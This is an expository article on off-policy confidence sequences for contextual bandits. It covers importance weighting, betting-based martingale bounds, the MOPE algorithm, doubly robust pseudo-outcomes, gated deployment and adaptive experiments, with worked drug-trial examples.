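# Off-policy confidence sequences for contextual bandits: the work of Karampatziakis, Mineiro, Ramdas, Waudby-Smith and Wu

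## Judging an untried policy from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using data collected under a different rule. A hospital or news site can use it to estimate from records of past decisions whether a new rule would do better, before taking the risk of running it. In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), Nikos Karampatziakis, Paul Mineiro and Aaditya Ramdas gave error bounds for these estimates that stay valid however often an analyst checks them. They knew of no earlier bounds of that kind for this problem. With Ian Waudby-Smith and Lili Wu, they extended the method in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) to data collected under rules that are updated as the data come in.

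Both papers work with contextual bandits, in which someone repeatedly sees a context, takes an action and observes the reward of that action alone. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial. A patient arrives with an age and a medical history (the context, x). The doctor gives a placebo, a low dose or a high dose (the action, a) and later sees whether the symptoms subsided (the reward, r, on a scale from 0 to 1). Nobody learns what the other two options would have done for that patient.

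A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The logging policy, h, collected the data. The target policy, π, is the one being evaluated, and it may never have been used. Its value, v, is the expected reward when π chooses the actions. For now, h is fixed and the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, as in the first paper.

### Importance weights

The average reward in the log estimates the value of h, which is the wrong policy. The standard correction multiplies each reward by an importance weight, w = π(a|x)/h(a|x), so that an action counts for more if π would take it more often than h did. In a given context x, the expected value of w r under the logging policy is

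Σ_a h(a|x) · [π(a|x)/h(a|x)] · E[r | x, a] = Σ_a π(a|x) · E[r | x, a].

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the expected reward under π in that context. Averaging over contexts gives E[w r] = v, so the mean of w r over the log is an unbiased estimate of v. Replacing the reward with 1 gives E[w] = 1 by the same cancellation.

The cancellation fails if π sometimes takes an action that h never takes in that context. The log then has no record of what the action does there, and its term drops out of the sum. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, observe that with nonnegative rewards the estimate is then biased downwards, so a lower bound on v remains valid, but no amount of data will recover v itself. Both confidence-sequence papers exclude this case by requiring that π take only actions that h can take. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro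 (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, describe a common way to guarantee this, which is to make h give every action at least some positive minimum probability. No weight can then exceed 1 divided by that minimum.

Large weights increase the variance of an estimate even when they are correct. Suppose h gives a new drug to each patient with probability 0.2, π always gives it, and the drug works with probability 0.6. The weight is 5 for patients who got the drug and 0 for the rest, so w r is 5 with probability 0.12 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.6, which matches the true success rate under π, and its variance is 2.64. Rewards from running π directly would have variance 0.24, so an estimate from the log requires eleven times as many patients for the same precision. If h gave the drug to one patient in a thousand, the variance would be about 600.

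Thomas and colleagues faced a far worse case because they studied sequences of up to 20 decisions, in which the weights multiply. On a simulated driving task, the weighted reward could in principle reach about 10^9.4, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316 and the mean was 0.191. The classical Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, whose width scales with the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot fall below 0. Their own bound, which cuts off the upper tail at a threshold chosen from separate data, gave 0.154. Cutting the tail can only lower the mean, so this remains a valid lower limit.

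### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

A 95% confidence interval from n rounds contains v with probability at least 95%, provided the analyst fixed n beforehand. In practice, people look at the result, find it inconclusive and collect more data. Thomas and colleagues did this in a simulation of online advertising. From 2 million user histories they obtained a lower limit of 0.077 for a new policy, against about 0.0765 for the old one. The guaranteed gain might have been too small to justify switching, so they gathered 3 million more histories, and the limit rose to 0.0803. Both limits were correct, since the new policy's true value was about 0.086. But neither 95% guarantee covers the whole procedure of looking, continuing and looking again. Even if both sample sizes had been fixed in advance, the guarantee that both limits hold would be only 90%.

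Each time an analyst checks an ordinary confidence interval, there is another chance that it excludes the true value. The interval narrows as data accumulate, but the estimate keeps fluctuating, so the true value eventually falls outside. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) describe the extreme case in *Always Valid Inference*. An analyst who is willing to wait indefinitely, and who stops the first time an ordinary test is significant, will reject a true null hypothesis with probability 100%. At 10,000 observations, the error rate can already be more than double the nominal rate.

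In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) measured how often repeated testing produces a false positive in simulated surveys where the true effect was exactly zero. They ran an ordinary 5% test after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The test rejected the true value of zero at least once in about 35% of 1,000 simulations, while an anytime-valid test did so in fewer than 5%. The result also applies to confidence intervals, since an interval is the set of values that a test does not reject.

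One older remedy is to fix the times of the looks in advance, as clinical trials do. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) calls such restrictions typically infeasible for online experiments, and credits Herbert Robbins and colleagues with pioneering the alternative, the confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is uniformly valid over an unbounded time horizon. If C_n is the interval after n rounds, the two guarantees are:

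- Confidence interval: for each n, P(v is in C_n) ≥ 1 − α.
- Confidence sequence: P(v is in C_n for all n) ≥ 1 − α.

The two guarantees differ in where "for all n" appears. Under the first, the 5% of datasets that give a wrong interval at round 100 may differ from the 5% that give one at round 200, so the total can grow each time the analyst checks. Under the second, the probability of ever getting a wrong interval is at most α. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the interval being valid at any stopping time, meaning any sample size that someone chooses using only the data so far.

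Confidence sequences are valid at every sample size, but they are wider than ordinary intervals. When Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals at the final sample size excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while confidence sequences excluded it for 20.

### A confidence sequence from a single bet

The simplest off-policy confidence sequence comes from an imaginary gambler. For every candidate value v' between 0 and 1, the gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets that the true value is higher than v'. Before each round the gambler picks a stake λ ≥ 0 using past data only. After the round, the wealth is multiplied by

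1 + λ(w r − v').

The wealth rises when w r is large and falls when it is zero. Since w r is never negative, each round multiplies the wealth by at least 1 − λv'. The wealth therefore stays positive as long as λ is below 1/v', and the gambler can choose such a λ without knowing how large the weights can get.

In the game where v' equals v, the stake λ is fixed given the past and w r has mean v, so the expected factor by which wealth is multiplied is 1 + λ(v − v) = 1. Expected wealth after the round therefore equals wealth before it. This makes the wealth a nonnegative martingale, so no betting scheme makes a profit on average in this game.

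Ville's inequality turns that fact into a bound that holds at all times at once. A nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. To see why, suppose α is 1/20 and the gambler quits on first reaching a wealth of 20. The game is fair, so expected wealth on quitting cannot exceed the initial 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, those successes alone would push the expectation above 1. Markov's inequality gives the same bound, but only at one fixed time.

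After each round, the confidence sequence keeps every candidate v' whose wealth is below 1/α. It excludes the true value v only if the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α in the game at v, the one fair game. This happens with probability at most α. Testing infinitely many candidates doesn't raise the error rate, because only the game at v can produce an error. The analyst may also discard a candidate permanently once its wealth reaches 1/α, which keeps the intervals from ever widening and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

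So far this excludes only values that are too low. The obvious way to exclude high ones is a negative stake, but then a single large weight could drive the wealth below zero, and preventing that requires a known limit on the weights. The papers instead use a mirror image. From the two identities, w(1 − r) has mean 1 − v, and it too is never negative. The gambler plays the same game on failures, multiplying wealth by

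1 + λ(w(1 − r) − (1 − v')),

with λ below 1/(1 − v'). A lower bound on 1 − v is an upper bound on v. Waudby-Smith and colleagues trace this use of mirroring to Thomas and colleagues. For a two-sided 95% sequence, each side gets half of the error allowance, so the threshold rises from 20 to 40.

### The drug example, round by round

In the new drug example, w r is 5 in 12% of rounds and 0 in the rest, so the true value is 0.6. The gambler stakes λ = 0.2 every time.

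| Candidate v' | Factor if w r = 5 | Factor if w r = 0 | Mean factor | Mean change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.06 | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.02 | −0.016 |
| 0.6 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.037 |

Because the factors multiply, the last column determines how wealth changes in a typical run. Against v' = 0.3, the logarithm of wealth grows by about 0.025 a round and must reach log 20, or about 3.0. The gambler therefore needs about 120 rounds to exclude 0.3 (about 147 for the two-sided version), though the number can vary a good deal between runs. At the true value the factors average exactly 1, since 0.12 × 1.88 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 1. Wealth in that game usually shrinks, but rare streaks of successes keep the average from falling.

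In the middle row, the value 0.5 is false and the bet is favourable on average, yet the gambler goes broke because a stake of 0.2 is too large for so slim an edge. If the gambler never changes the stake, the lower limit stops rising near 0.42, however much data there is. A stake of 0.044 would exclude 0.5 in about 1,400 rounds. The 95% guarantee holds for both stakes and for any other permitted rule that uses only past data, so a bad rule leaves the interval wide but does not raise its error rate above 5%.

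The upper limit works the same way, using w(1 − r), which is 5 with probability 0.08 and otherwise 0. A stake of 0.6 against v' = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 3.94 or 0.94 each round, and the wealth typically reaches 20 in about 57 rounds.

### Where the method came from

Before the betting construction was used on logged decisions, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed it for observations between 0 and 1 in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. They credited Jean Ville for the link between martingales and gambling, and Robbins and collaborators for the early confidence sequences. A discussant wrote in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas* (2023) that the new methods beat the best known bounds in practice, sometimes by a vast margin, even for a sample size fixed in advance. Importance-weighted rewards can far exceed the upper limit of 1, but the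 single-bet version requires only that they be at least 0.

The other ancestor is the interval of Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro. They consider all probability distributions over pairs (w, r) in which w averages 1, and keep a candidate v' if some such distribution, with w r averaging v', makes the observed data likely enough. In their experiments the result was much narrower than an interval from a binomial approximation, and it avoided the habitual undercoverage of a Gaussian one. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, however, and applies to one sample size at a time. To compute it, one maximises over β and τ the sum of

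log(1 + β(w − 1) + τ(w r − v'))

across the rounds. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas recognised this sum as the logarithm of a gambler's wealth, with a second bet, on w − 1, alongside the bet on w r − v'.

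## The 2021 method: betting against candidate values

Karampatziakis and colleagues give the gambler a second bet. In the game against a candidate value v', each round multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ1(w − 1) + λ2(w r − v').

The stake λ2 plays the same role as λ in the single-bet game, while λ1 is a stake on the importance weight alone. The gambler sets both from past data, and either may be negative. When v' is the true value, w − 1 and w r − v' both have mean zero, so the expected factor is 1 for any stakes, and the same rule for discarding candidates applies.

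As in the previous section, the method assumes independent rounds from one distribution, a fixed logging policy that can take every action π takes, and rewards between 0 and 1. The two-bet game also needs a known maximum importance weight, w_max, because a large weight could bankrupt a gambler whose λ1 is negative.

### From likelihood to wealth

The two-bet factor comes from the empirical-likelihood interval of Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, which tests each v' under two constraints: w must average 1 and w r must average v'. Without the constraints, the distribution that makes the data most likely would give each of the n observed pairs probability 1/n. With them, the best distribution gives an observed pair the probability

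1 / (n · [1 + λ1(w − 1) + λ2(w r − v')]),

where λ1 and λ2 are the Lagrange multipliers of the two constraints. The bracket is the gambler's factor. Multiplying over all n pairs shows that imposing v' lowers the likelihood by exactly the amount a gambler would have earned by using those two stakes throughout. If v' makes the data a thousand times less likely, those stakes would have turned 1 into 1,000.

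No other fixed stakes would have earned more. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which applies the same duality to checking language-model labels, gives a short proof for a single bet. The factors average 1 under any distribution that meets the constraint, so the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means limits their product.

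The two methods differ in when they choose the stakes. The older interval uses the best stakes in hindsight, which make a profit even against the true value, so its threshold has to come from large-sample theory. At the 95% level, it keeps v' if the best log wealth is within about 1.92 of the best log wealth from betting on w − 1 alone. The confidence sequence uses stakes set in advance, so the game at the true value is fair and the threshold of log 20, about 3.0, is valid at every sample size.

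A different form of bet would not improve on this one. The hypothesis "w averages 1 and w r averages v'" fixes the means of two quantities, and *Optimal e-value testing for properly constrained hypotheses* (2024) proves that the optimal one-round factors for hypotheses of this kind all have this linear form.

### Why bet on a quantity whose mean is known?

Because w averages 1 under every candidate, a bet on w − 1 cannot make money on average, but it can serve as a hedge. The table compares the best single stake with the best pair when the gambler in the drug example wants to exclude the false value 0.5.

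| Outcome | Probability | Factor, one bet (λ = 0.044) | Factor, two bets (λ1 = −0.04, λ2 = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given, worked | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Drug given, failed | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Drug not given | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean change in log wealth | | +0.0021 | +0.0040 |

A patient who did not get the drug provides no information about whether it works, but the single bet still loses about 2% of the gambler's wealth on each such patient. The second bet cancels that loss, so the gambler can stake more on the patients who did get the drug. Wealth typically reaches 20 after about 740 rounds instead of 1,400.

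With these stakes, the gambler effectively bets on w r − ½(w − 1), which has the same mean as w r but a variance of 1.24 instead of 2.64.

The size of the hedge depends on w_max. In the drug example no weight exceeds 5, so a λ1 of −0.04 is safe. If the analyst could guarantee only that weights stay below 100, the main algorithm in the 2021 paper would limit λ1 to about −0.004 at the same λ2, and most of the hedge's benefit would disappear.

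### MOPE: a fast way to choose the stakes

Follow-the-leader, a natural rule for choosing the stakes, uses the pair that would have earned the most against v' so far. It is slow because the computer must store every past round and solve a new optimisation problem for each candidate in every round. MOPE (martingale off-policy evaluation), the paper's main algorithm, avoids both the storage and the repeated optimisation.

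It first replaces the logarithm of wealth with a quadratic. For every x ≥ −1/2,

ln(1 + x) ≥ x + ψx², with ψ = 2 − 4 ln 2 ≈ −0.77.

Here x is the gain or loss in one round as a fraction of wealth, so the inequality applies as long as the gambler never risks more than half the wealth at once. The sum of the right-hand side over the rounds depends on the data only through a few running totals of w, w r, their squares and their product, so MOPE updates these totals instead of storing the individual rounds.

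Next, MOPE uses the same stakes against many candidates. One pair of stakes cannot work for all of them, because λ2 must be positive to exclude values that are too low and negative to exclude values that are too high. MOPE therefore splits the initial wealth in half. One half bets against low candidates, and the other bets against high candidates by replacing r and v' with 1 − r and 1 − v'. If either half grows by a factor of 2/α, the total reaches 1/α.

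The stakes still have to be chosen for one candidate value. Stakes chosen for a value far below the truth are too large for values close to the truth, and the best stake against the true value is zero, which would exclude nothing. MOPE uses the stakes that work best against the lower end of the current interval, which is the lowest value not yet excluded.

To be safe against every v' between 0 and 1, the stakes must lie in the triangle defined by λ2 ≥ 0, λ1 + λ2 ≤ 1/2 and λ2 − λ1(w_max − 1) ≤ 1/2. If the best point for the quadratic lies outside this triangle, MOPE compares the three corners and at most one point on each side.

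Finally, once the past stakes are fixed, the lower bound on log wealth is a quadratic function of v'. MOPE sets this bound equal to ln(2/α) and solves for v'. The largest root becomes the new lower limit, unless the old one was higher. All smaller candidates are rejected too, because when λ2 ≥ 0, wealth against a smaller v' is at least as large. The mirrored half gives the upper limit in the same way. Time per round and memory stay constant as the log grows.

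Karampatziakis and colleagues also considered Online Newton Step, a standard online-learning algorithm, but found no efficient way to track its wealth against every candidate. Some other confidence sequences rely on a theoretical limit to how far an online algorithm can fall behind the best fixed stakes. MOPE instead uses a lower bound on the wealth its bets have earned, so its intervals do not have to allow for the worst case that limit covers.

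### Scalar betting

The paper's simpler alternative, scalar betting, chooses only λ2 and then sets λ1 to protect the gambler in the worst of three outcomes: a maximum weight with a reward of 1, a maximum weight with a reward of 0, or a zero weight. This gives λ1 = 0 when λ2 is positive and λ1 = −λ2 when it is negative. Substituting these values into the two-bet factor gives the two single-bet games of the previous section, which don't require knowing the maximum weight.

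Write ξ = w r − v' for the outcome of one past round. Using another quadratic bound on the logarithm, the algorithm sets the next stake to

λ = Σξ / (Σξ + Σξ²).

The stake is large when past outcomes were consistently favourable and small when they varied a lot. In the drug example, the stake against a candidate value of 0.5 would settle near 0.036, slightly below the ideal 0.044. As in MOPE, the algorithm bets against the edge of the current interval and finds the new edge by solving a quadratic.

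### Coverage, width and running time

To test coverage, Karampatziakis and colleagues simulated 1,000 sequences of 100,000 pairs (w, r), each sequence from a different distribution. Weights could be 0, 0.5, 2 or 100, with E[w] = 1 and E[w²] = 10, and the true value was uniform between 0 and 1. A weight of 100 therefore occurs at most once in 1,000 rounds on average, so rare rounds carry much of the information. At a nominal level of 95%, MOPE's coverage approached 95% from above. Scalar betting's coverage was higher, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

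A second experiment compared MOPE with versions that each lacked one of its components. The simulations used true values of 0.05 and 0.5 and second moments E[w²] of 10 and 50, and each ran for 500,000 rounds. The widths are averages over 10 repetitions, and the running times are for the setting with the highest variance.

| Method | Seconds for 500,000 samples | Width compared with MOPE |
|---|---|---|
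| MOPE | 32 | – |
| Scalar betting | 14.5 | wider |
| Separate stakes for each of 200 candidates | 10,440 | narrower, by little except in the hardest setting |
| Exact log wealth in place of the quadratic | 15,882 | the same or wider |

Separate stakes make the interval somewhat narrower, but computing it takes nearly three hours instead of half a minute. The asymptotic interval from the 2019 work was narrower than all the confidence sequences in the comparison, though MOPE came fairly close.

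Surprisingly, exact optimisation did no better than an approximation. Karampatziakis and colleagues suggest that this is because betting too much does more harm than betting too little. For small stakes, betting c times the ideal amount yields a fraction 2c − c² of the best possible growth, so half the ideal stake keeps 75% of the growth and double the ideal stake keeps none. Maximising past wealth can overshoot the ideal, whereas the quadratic bound tends to undershoot it. By the same small-stakes approximation, MOPE's value of ψ leads to stakes of about 65% of the ideal, which would keep about 88% of the growth.

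The code is public in *mope*, a repository by the GitHub user n17s, and includes the slower versions as well as the extensions below.

### Adding a reward predictor

Many systems already have a model that predicts the reward of each action. Let q(x, a) be its prediction, between 0 and 1, and define

c = w q(x, a) − Σ_a' π(a'|x) q(x, a').

The second term is the expected prediction under π, and the first is an importance-weighted estimate of it, so c has mean zero. Replacing w r with w r − c in the bet therefore leaves the guarantee intact even if the predictor is wrong. The advantage is easier to see after rearranging:

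w r − c = w(r − q(x, a)) + Σ_a' π(a'|x) q(x, a').

The weight now multiplies the prediction error instead of the whole reward. If the predictor is accurate, a weight of 100 does little harm. The predictor may also learn during the experiment, provided each prediction uses only data from past rounds.

A bad predictor can increase the variance. Even a good one limits the size of the bets, because w r − c can be far below zero. A weight of 100 on an action with a predicted reward of 1 and an actual reward of 0 can give about −99. Karampatziakis and colleagues propose a double hedge, which divides the wealth equally between games with the predictor and games without it. Each kind has a low side and a high side, so there are four games, and one of them must grow by a factor of 4/α instead of 2/α to exclude a candidate. At the 95% level, the threshold rises from 40 to 80. This adds only ln 2, or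 about 0.7, to the required log wealth, however long the experiment lasts.

They tested this on mnist8m, a large collection of handwritten digits. The context was an image, the action was a guess from 0 to 9, and the reward was 1 for a correct guess. They used the first million images to train three models: a simple classifier as h, a more flexible one as π, and a reward predictor. The system that collected the data chose each digit with probability 0.9 h + 0.01, which kept every weight at or below 100. The value of π, estimated from another million images, was about 0.9385.

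In 99.9% confidence sequences averaged over five runs of 10,000 samples, the predictor made the lower limit much higher but the upper limit somewhat worse, probably because π is rarely wrong. The upper limit depends on w(1 − r), which is usually zero already, so the predictor had little variance to remove but still restricted the stakes. The double hedge did about as well as the better method for each limit.

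### Gated deployment

In practice, the question is often whether to replace the current policy with a new one. Gated deployment holds the new policy back while the current one continues to collect data, and releases it only when a confidence sequence shows that it is better. Since h collects the data, its value is the mean of r. The difference between the two values is therefore the mean of w r − r, and the game against a candidate difference d' multiplies wealth by

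1 + λ1(w − 1) + λ2(w r − r − d').

If the lower limit rises above zero, the analyst deploys π. If the upper limit falls below zero, the analyst discards it. (For the upper limit, the paper's appendix prints 1 − d' where a fair mirrored game needs −d', apparently a misprint.)

On the digit data, with α = 0.01, the true difference was about 0.17 in favour of π. The lower limit, averaged over five runs, crossed zero after 657 samples. Karampatziakis and colleagues compared this with an A/B test, which runs each policy on half of the cases. With the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the A/B test needed 440 samples, 220 per policy, for the same conclusion. It needed fewer because rewards from running π directly have no large weights. But early on, the off-policy interval was tighter because it uses every sample to evaluate both policies.

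The A/B test must deploy π before anyone knows whether π is good. If π had been the worse policy, the test would still have used it 220 times. With gated deployment, the paper argues, a system whose current policy is the better one "would never have to experience any regret", meaning reward lost by using a worse policy.

If π is worse, the lower limit can still cross zero at some point with probability up to α. At α = 0.01, a team that tries 100 inferior policies could wrongly approve one on average.

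Exploration also costs reward, since the logging policy must sometimes take actions it considers inferior. In the digit experiment, the probabilities 0.9 h + 0.01 amount to a random guess 10% of the time. A random guess is right one time in ten, so these guesses contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the logger's value. The paper does not separate this effect from the reported gap, but its figures allow an estimate, if the 0.17 compares π with the logger as it actually ran:

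- Value of the logger: 0.9385 − 0.17 ≈ 0.77.
- Value of h without exploration: (0.9385 − 0.17 − 0.01) / 0.9 ≈ 0.84.
- Gap between π and h without exploration: 0.9385 − 0.84 ≈ 0.10.

On this inference, about 0.07 of the gap of 0.17 reflects random guessing by the logger, not a weakness of h.

The same arithmetic applies when the current policy is better. If π were in production and explored at the same rate, its value would fall from 0.9385 to about 0.855, a loss of 0.084 per round. An A/B test that used the worse policy 220 times, at the reported gap of 0.17, would lose about 37 correct answers, as many as exploration would lose in about 450 rounds. A system that already explores in order to learn incurs this loss anyway, so gated deployment adds no further loss before the new policy is deployed.

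## Logging policies that learn and weights with no known bound

A contextual bandit algorithm updates its logging policy as rewards come in, so that it takes the better actions more often. The 2021 guarantees do not cover data logged this way, because they assume a fixed logging policy and independent rounds. The two-bet game also needs a known maximum weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues drop all three conditions. In their setup, before each round t, a learning algorithm uses everything observed so far to choose the logging policy h_t. A context then arrives, the algorithm draws an action from h_t, and the reward follows.

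They set five requirements for every method in the paper:

1. Coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size, not just approximately in large samples.
2. The method assumes no parametric model of contexts, policies or rewards.
3. The intervals are anytime-valid.
4. The logging policy may depend on all past data.
5. The analyst need not know the maximum weight. Each weight must be finite, but the weights need not have a common upper limit.

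Scalar betting, the simpler 2021 algorithm, already met all of these except the fourth.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues motivate the fifth with the example of a trial that gives a new drug to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most treated patients have a weight of 5, while the maximum is 1,000. Suppose the high-risk group is 1% of patients and the drug works 60% of the time in both groups. After 10,000 patients, a Hoeffding interval based on the maximum weight extends about 14 on either side of the estimate, although the true value lies between 0 and 1. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.03.

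A log of that size would usually contain no treated high-risk patient, since there is only one per 100,000 patients on average. Both limits are still valid because w r and w(1 − r) are never negative, so including such a patient could only have raised the averages used to compute the limits.

### Truncating the reward predictor

The 2021 reward predictor brought back the need for a known maximum, since a large weight on a wrong prediction could push the adjusted reward far below zero. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prevent this by truncating the prediction at k/w, where k ≥ 0 is a number that the analyst chooses from past data. Write w(a') for the weight π(a'|x)/h_t(a'|x) of any action a', and w for the weight of the action taken. The weighted reward w r is then replaced by

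φ = w · [r − min(q(x, a), k/w)] + Σ_a' π(a'|x) · min(q(x, a'), k/w(a')).

They call φ a doubly robust pseudo-outcome. In observational studies, "doubly robust" often describes how an estimator behaves when the analyst has to estimate the weights. Here the weights are known, and the predictor is used only to reduce variance.

The last term must use the weight of the action being averaged over. The paper uses the taken action's weight in both places. This is apparently a slip, because the proof works only if the two predictor terms cancel. In the drug example of the earlier sections, with a predicted success rate of 0.6 and k = 1, the printed version would have a mean of 0.92 instead of 0.6.

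Since π(a'|x) equals h_t(a'|x) · w(a'), the correct version can be rewritten as

φ = w r − min(w q(x, a), k) + Σ_a' h_t(a'|x) · min(w(a') q(x, a'), k).

The last term is the expected value of the middle term under h_t, so the two cancel on average and φ has mean v however bad the predictor is. The first and last terms are never negative, and the middle term subtracts at most k, so φ is never below −k.

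Setting k = 0 removes the predictor and recovers importance weighting. An infinite k removes the truncation and gives the standard doubly robust estimator.

### Theorem 1: the permitted bets

In the game against v', each round multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(φ − v').

Because φ is at least −k, this factor is at least 1 − λ(v' + k). Wealth therefore stays positive for any stake with 0 ≤ λ < 1/(v' + k). At the true value v, the expected factor is 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before. The lower limit is the smallest v' whose wealth is below 1/α. By Theorem 1 of the paper, this limit stays at or below v in all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. For the upper limit, the gambler replaces r, q and v' with 1 − r, 1 − q and 1 − v', so the stake must be below 1/(1 − v' + k).

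The guarantee still holds when the logging policy learns from past data. At the start of round t, those data have already fixed h_t, the predictor, k and the stake, so only the new context, action and reward are random. The weight divides by the same h_t used to draw the action, so the logging probabilities cancel within that round. The expected factor, given the past, is therefore 1, which is all that a martingale requires. This is true even if the algorithm changed its policy because of a lucky streak, since the change cannot depend on the next draw.

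The same argument does not require the rounds to be independent. The contexts may form a strongly dependent time series, provided that the expected reward under π, given the past, stays equal to v.

The choice of k affects only the width. The table shows three values of k for the drug example, again with a predicted success rate of 0.6. The last two columns give the typical number of rounds the best constant stake takes to reach a wealth of 20.

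| k | φ if drug worked | φ if drug failed | φ if not given | Variance | Rounds to exclude 0.1 | Rounds to exclude 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | 25 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.84 | 22 | 980 |
| 3 | 2.6 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 40 | 770 |

A small k helps in both games here. With k = 3, the lower variance nearly halves the time needed to exclude 0.5, but a failure now takes so much of the gambler's wealth that the gambler has to bet cautiously against 0.1. Raising k further would only hurt. At k = 10 the values of φ are the same as at k = 3, but the gambler must keep the stake against 0.1 below about 0.1, and excluding 0.1 takes about 70 rounds.

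Waudby-Smith and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with easily predicted rewards and true values of 0.6 and 0.1. A larger k made the intervals wider early on and narrower later. They suggest setting k to half of a rough guess at the largest weight, or to the median of past weights. They also suggest betting less when past outcomes have varied more and gradually reducing the bets over time, but note that no betting rule is best in every case.

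### A closed-form bound and fixed-sample intervals

Theorem 1 requires a numerical search over v'. Proposition 2 of the paper gives up some precision for a formula. It rescales the pseudo-outcomes to ξ = φ/(1 + k) and multiplies wealth in each round by

exp[λ(ξ − v'/(1 + k)) − ψ(λ)(ξ − ξ̂)²], with ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ.

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and ξ̂ is the average of past values of ξ, capped at 1/(1 + k). The rescaling and the cap keep ξ − ξ̂ at or above −1. The proof needs this because it uses the inequality exp(λb − ψ(λ)b²) ≤ 1 + λb, which holds for b ≥ −1. At the true value the expected factor is at most 1, so wealth is a supermartingale and Ville's inequality still applies.

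The logarithm of this wealth is linear in v', so the analyst can solve for the limit directly. If k is constant, the lower limit is

(1 + k) · [Σλξ − log(1/α) − Σψ(λ)(ξ − ξ̂)²] / Σλ,

or zero if that is negative. This is a weighted average of the pseudo-outcomes minus a margin that depends on their observed variation. In the paper's simulations the betting intervals were narrower, both with and without a predictor.

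Either method can also produce an interval for a sample size n fixed in advance. The analyst tunes the stakes for n, then takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit over the n rounds. This is valid because the underlying sequence covers v in all n rounds at once. In simulated 90% intervals, the betting version was the narrowest, followed by the closed-form version, which was still much narrower than the interval of Thomas and colleagues. Waudby-Smith and colleagues present these results as context, not as a comprehensive comparison.

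### What the log must contain

The analyst must know the logging probabilities, so the system must record them or be able to recompute them. With k = 0, the analyst needs only the probability of the action taken. With a predictor, the analyst also needs the probability of every other action that π might take. If the analyst has to estimate the probabilities, as in most observational studies, the cancellation is no longer exact and the guarantee does not apply.

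As before, the logging policy must be able to take every action that π might take. This rules out upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which always take the action with the highest optimistic estimate. Thompson sampling qualifies because it takes each action with the posterior probability that the action is best, though that probability can be hard to compute.

The method also requires that future contexts and rewards not depend on past actions or rewards, though they may depend on past contexts. If a doctor's earlier prescriptions influence which patients come later, for example, the method covers the value of π given the actions actually taken, which may differ from the value if π had been used from the start. Theorem 1 also assumes that the policy value is constant, and it can fail if the value changes.

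Finite weights are enough to make the interval valid, but not necessarily useful. If the logger in the drug example gave the drug to one patient in a thousand, the gambler would need about 320,000 patients to exclude 0.5, instead of 1,400.

The same problem can develop gradually as a learning algorithm explores less. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses these pseudo-outcomes to find the best of several candidate policies. Molitor assumes that the accumulated variance grows at most linearly in t, so that the intervals shrink at roughly the usual rate of 1/√t. A fixed minimum probability for every action is enough to satisfy this assumption. If the minimum instead falls like 1/√t and π favours an action the algorithm rarely chooses, the width shrinks only like t^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of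 four times.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) studies how an experimenter who controls the logging probabilities should choose them when several targets share one stream of data.

### Treatment effects in adaptive experiments

An experiment with a treatment and a control is a contextual bandit with two actions. The average treatment effect is the value of always treating minus the value of never treating. The simplest confidence sequence for this effect combines a sequence for each value, giving each half of the error allowance.

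Some adaptive experiments change the probability of treatment to keep the two groups balanced, as Efron's biased coin design does by favouring whichever group has fewer subjects. Others choose the probabilities that make the estimated effect most precise. The earlier confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues allowed such changes, but they required a known minimum probability of treatment or control, and their width grew as that minimum shrank. The new method allows probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, as long as each one is positive.

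Interpreting the result causally requires assuming that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment, which randomisation cannot guarantee. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a vaccine trial, where this assumption may fail because vaccinating one participant may protect another.

### Asymptotic intervals after bandit experiments

Other work derives intervals from central limit theorems for adaptively collected data. These intervals can be tighter. At 95% confidence, a normal interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A fixed-sample betting interval tuned to the same n extends about 2.7 standard errors in large samples, so matching the normal interval's width takes nearly twice as much data. The betting interval has guaranteed coverage at that n, whereas the normal interval has only approximate coverage. Neither is anytime-valid. Waudby-Smith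 and colleagues call the choice between guarantees and tightness a matter of philosophical preference.

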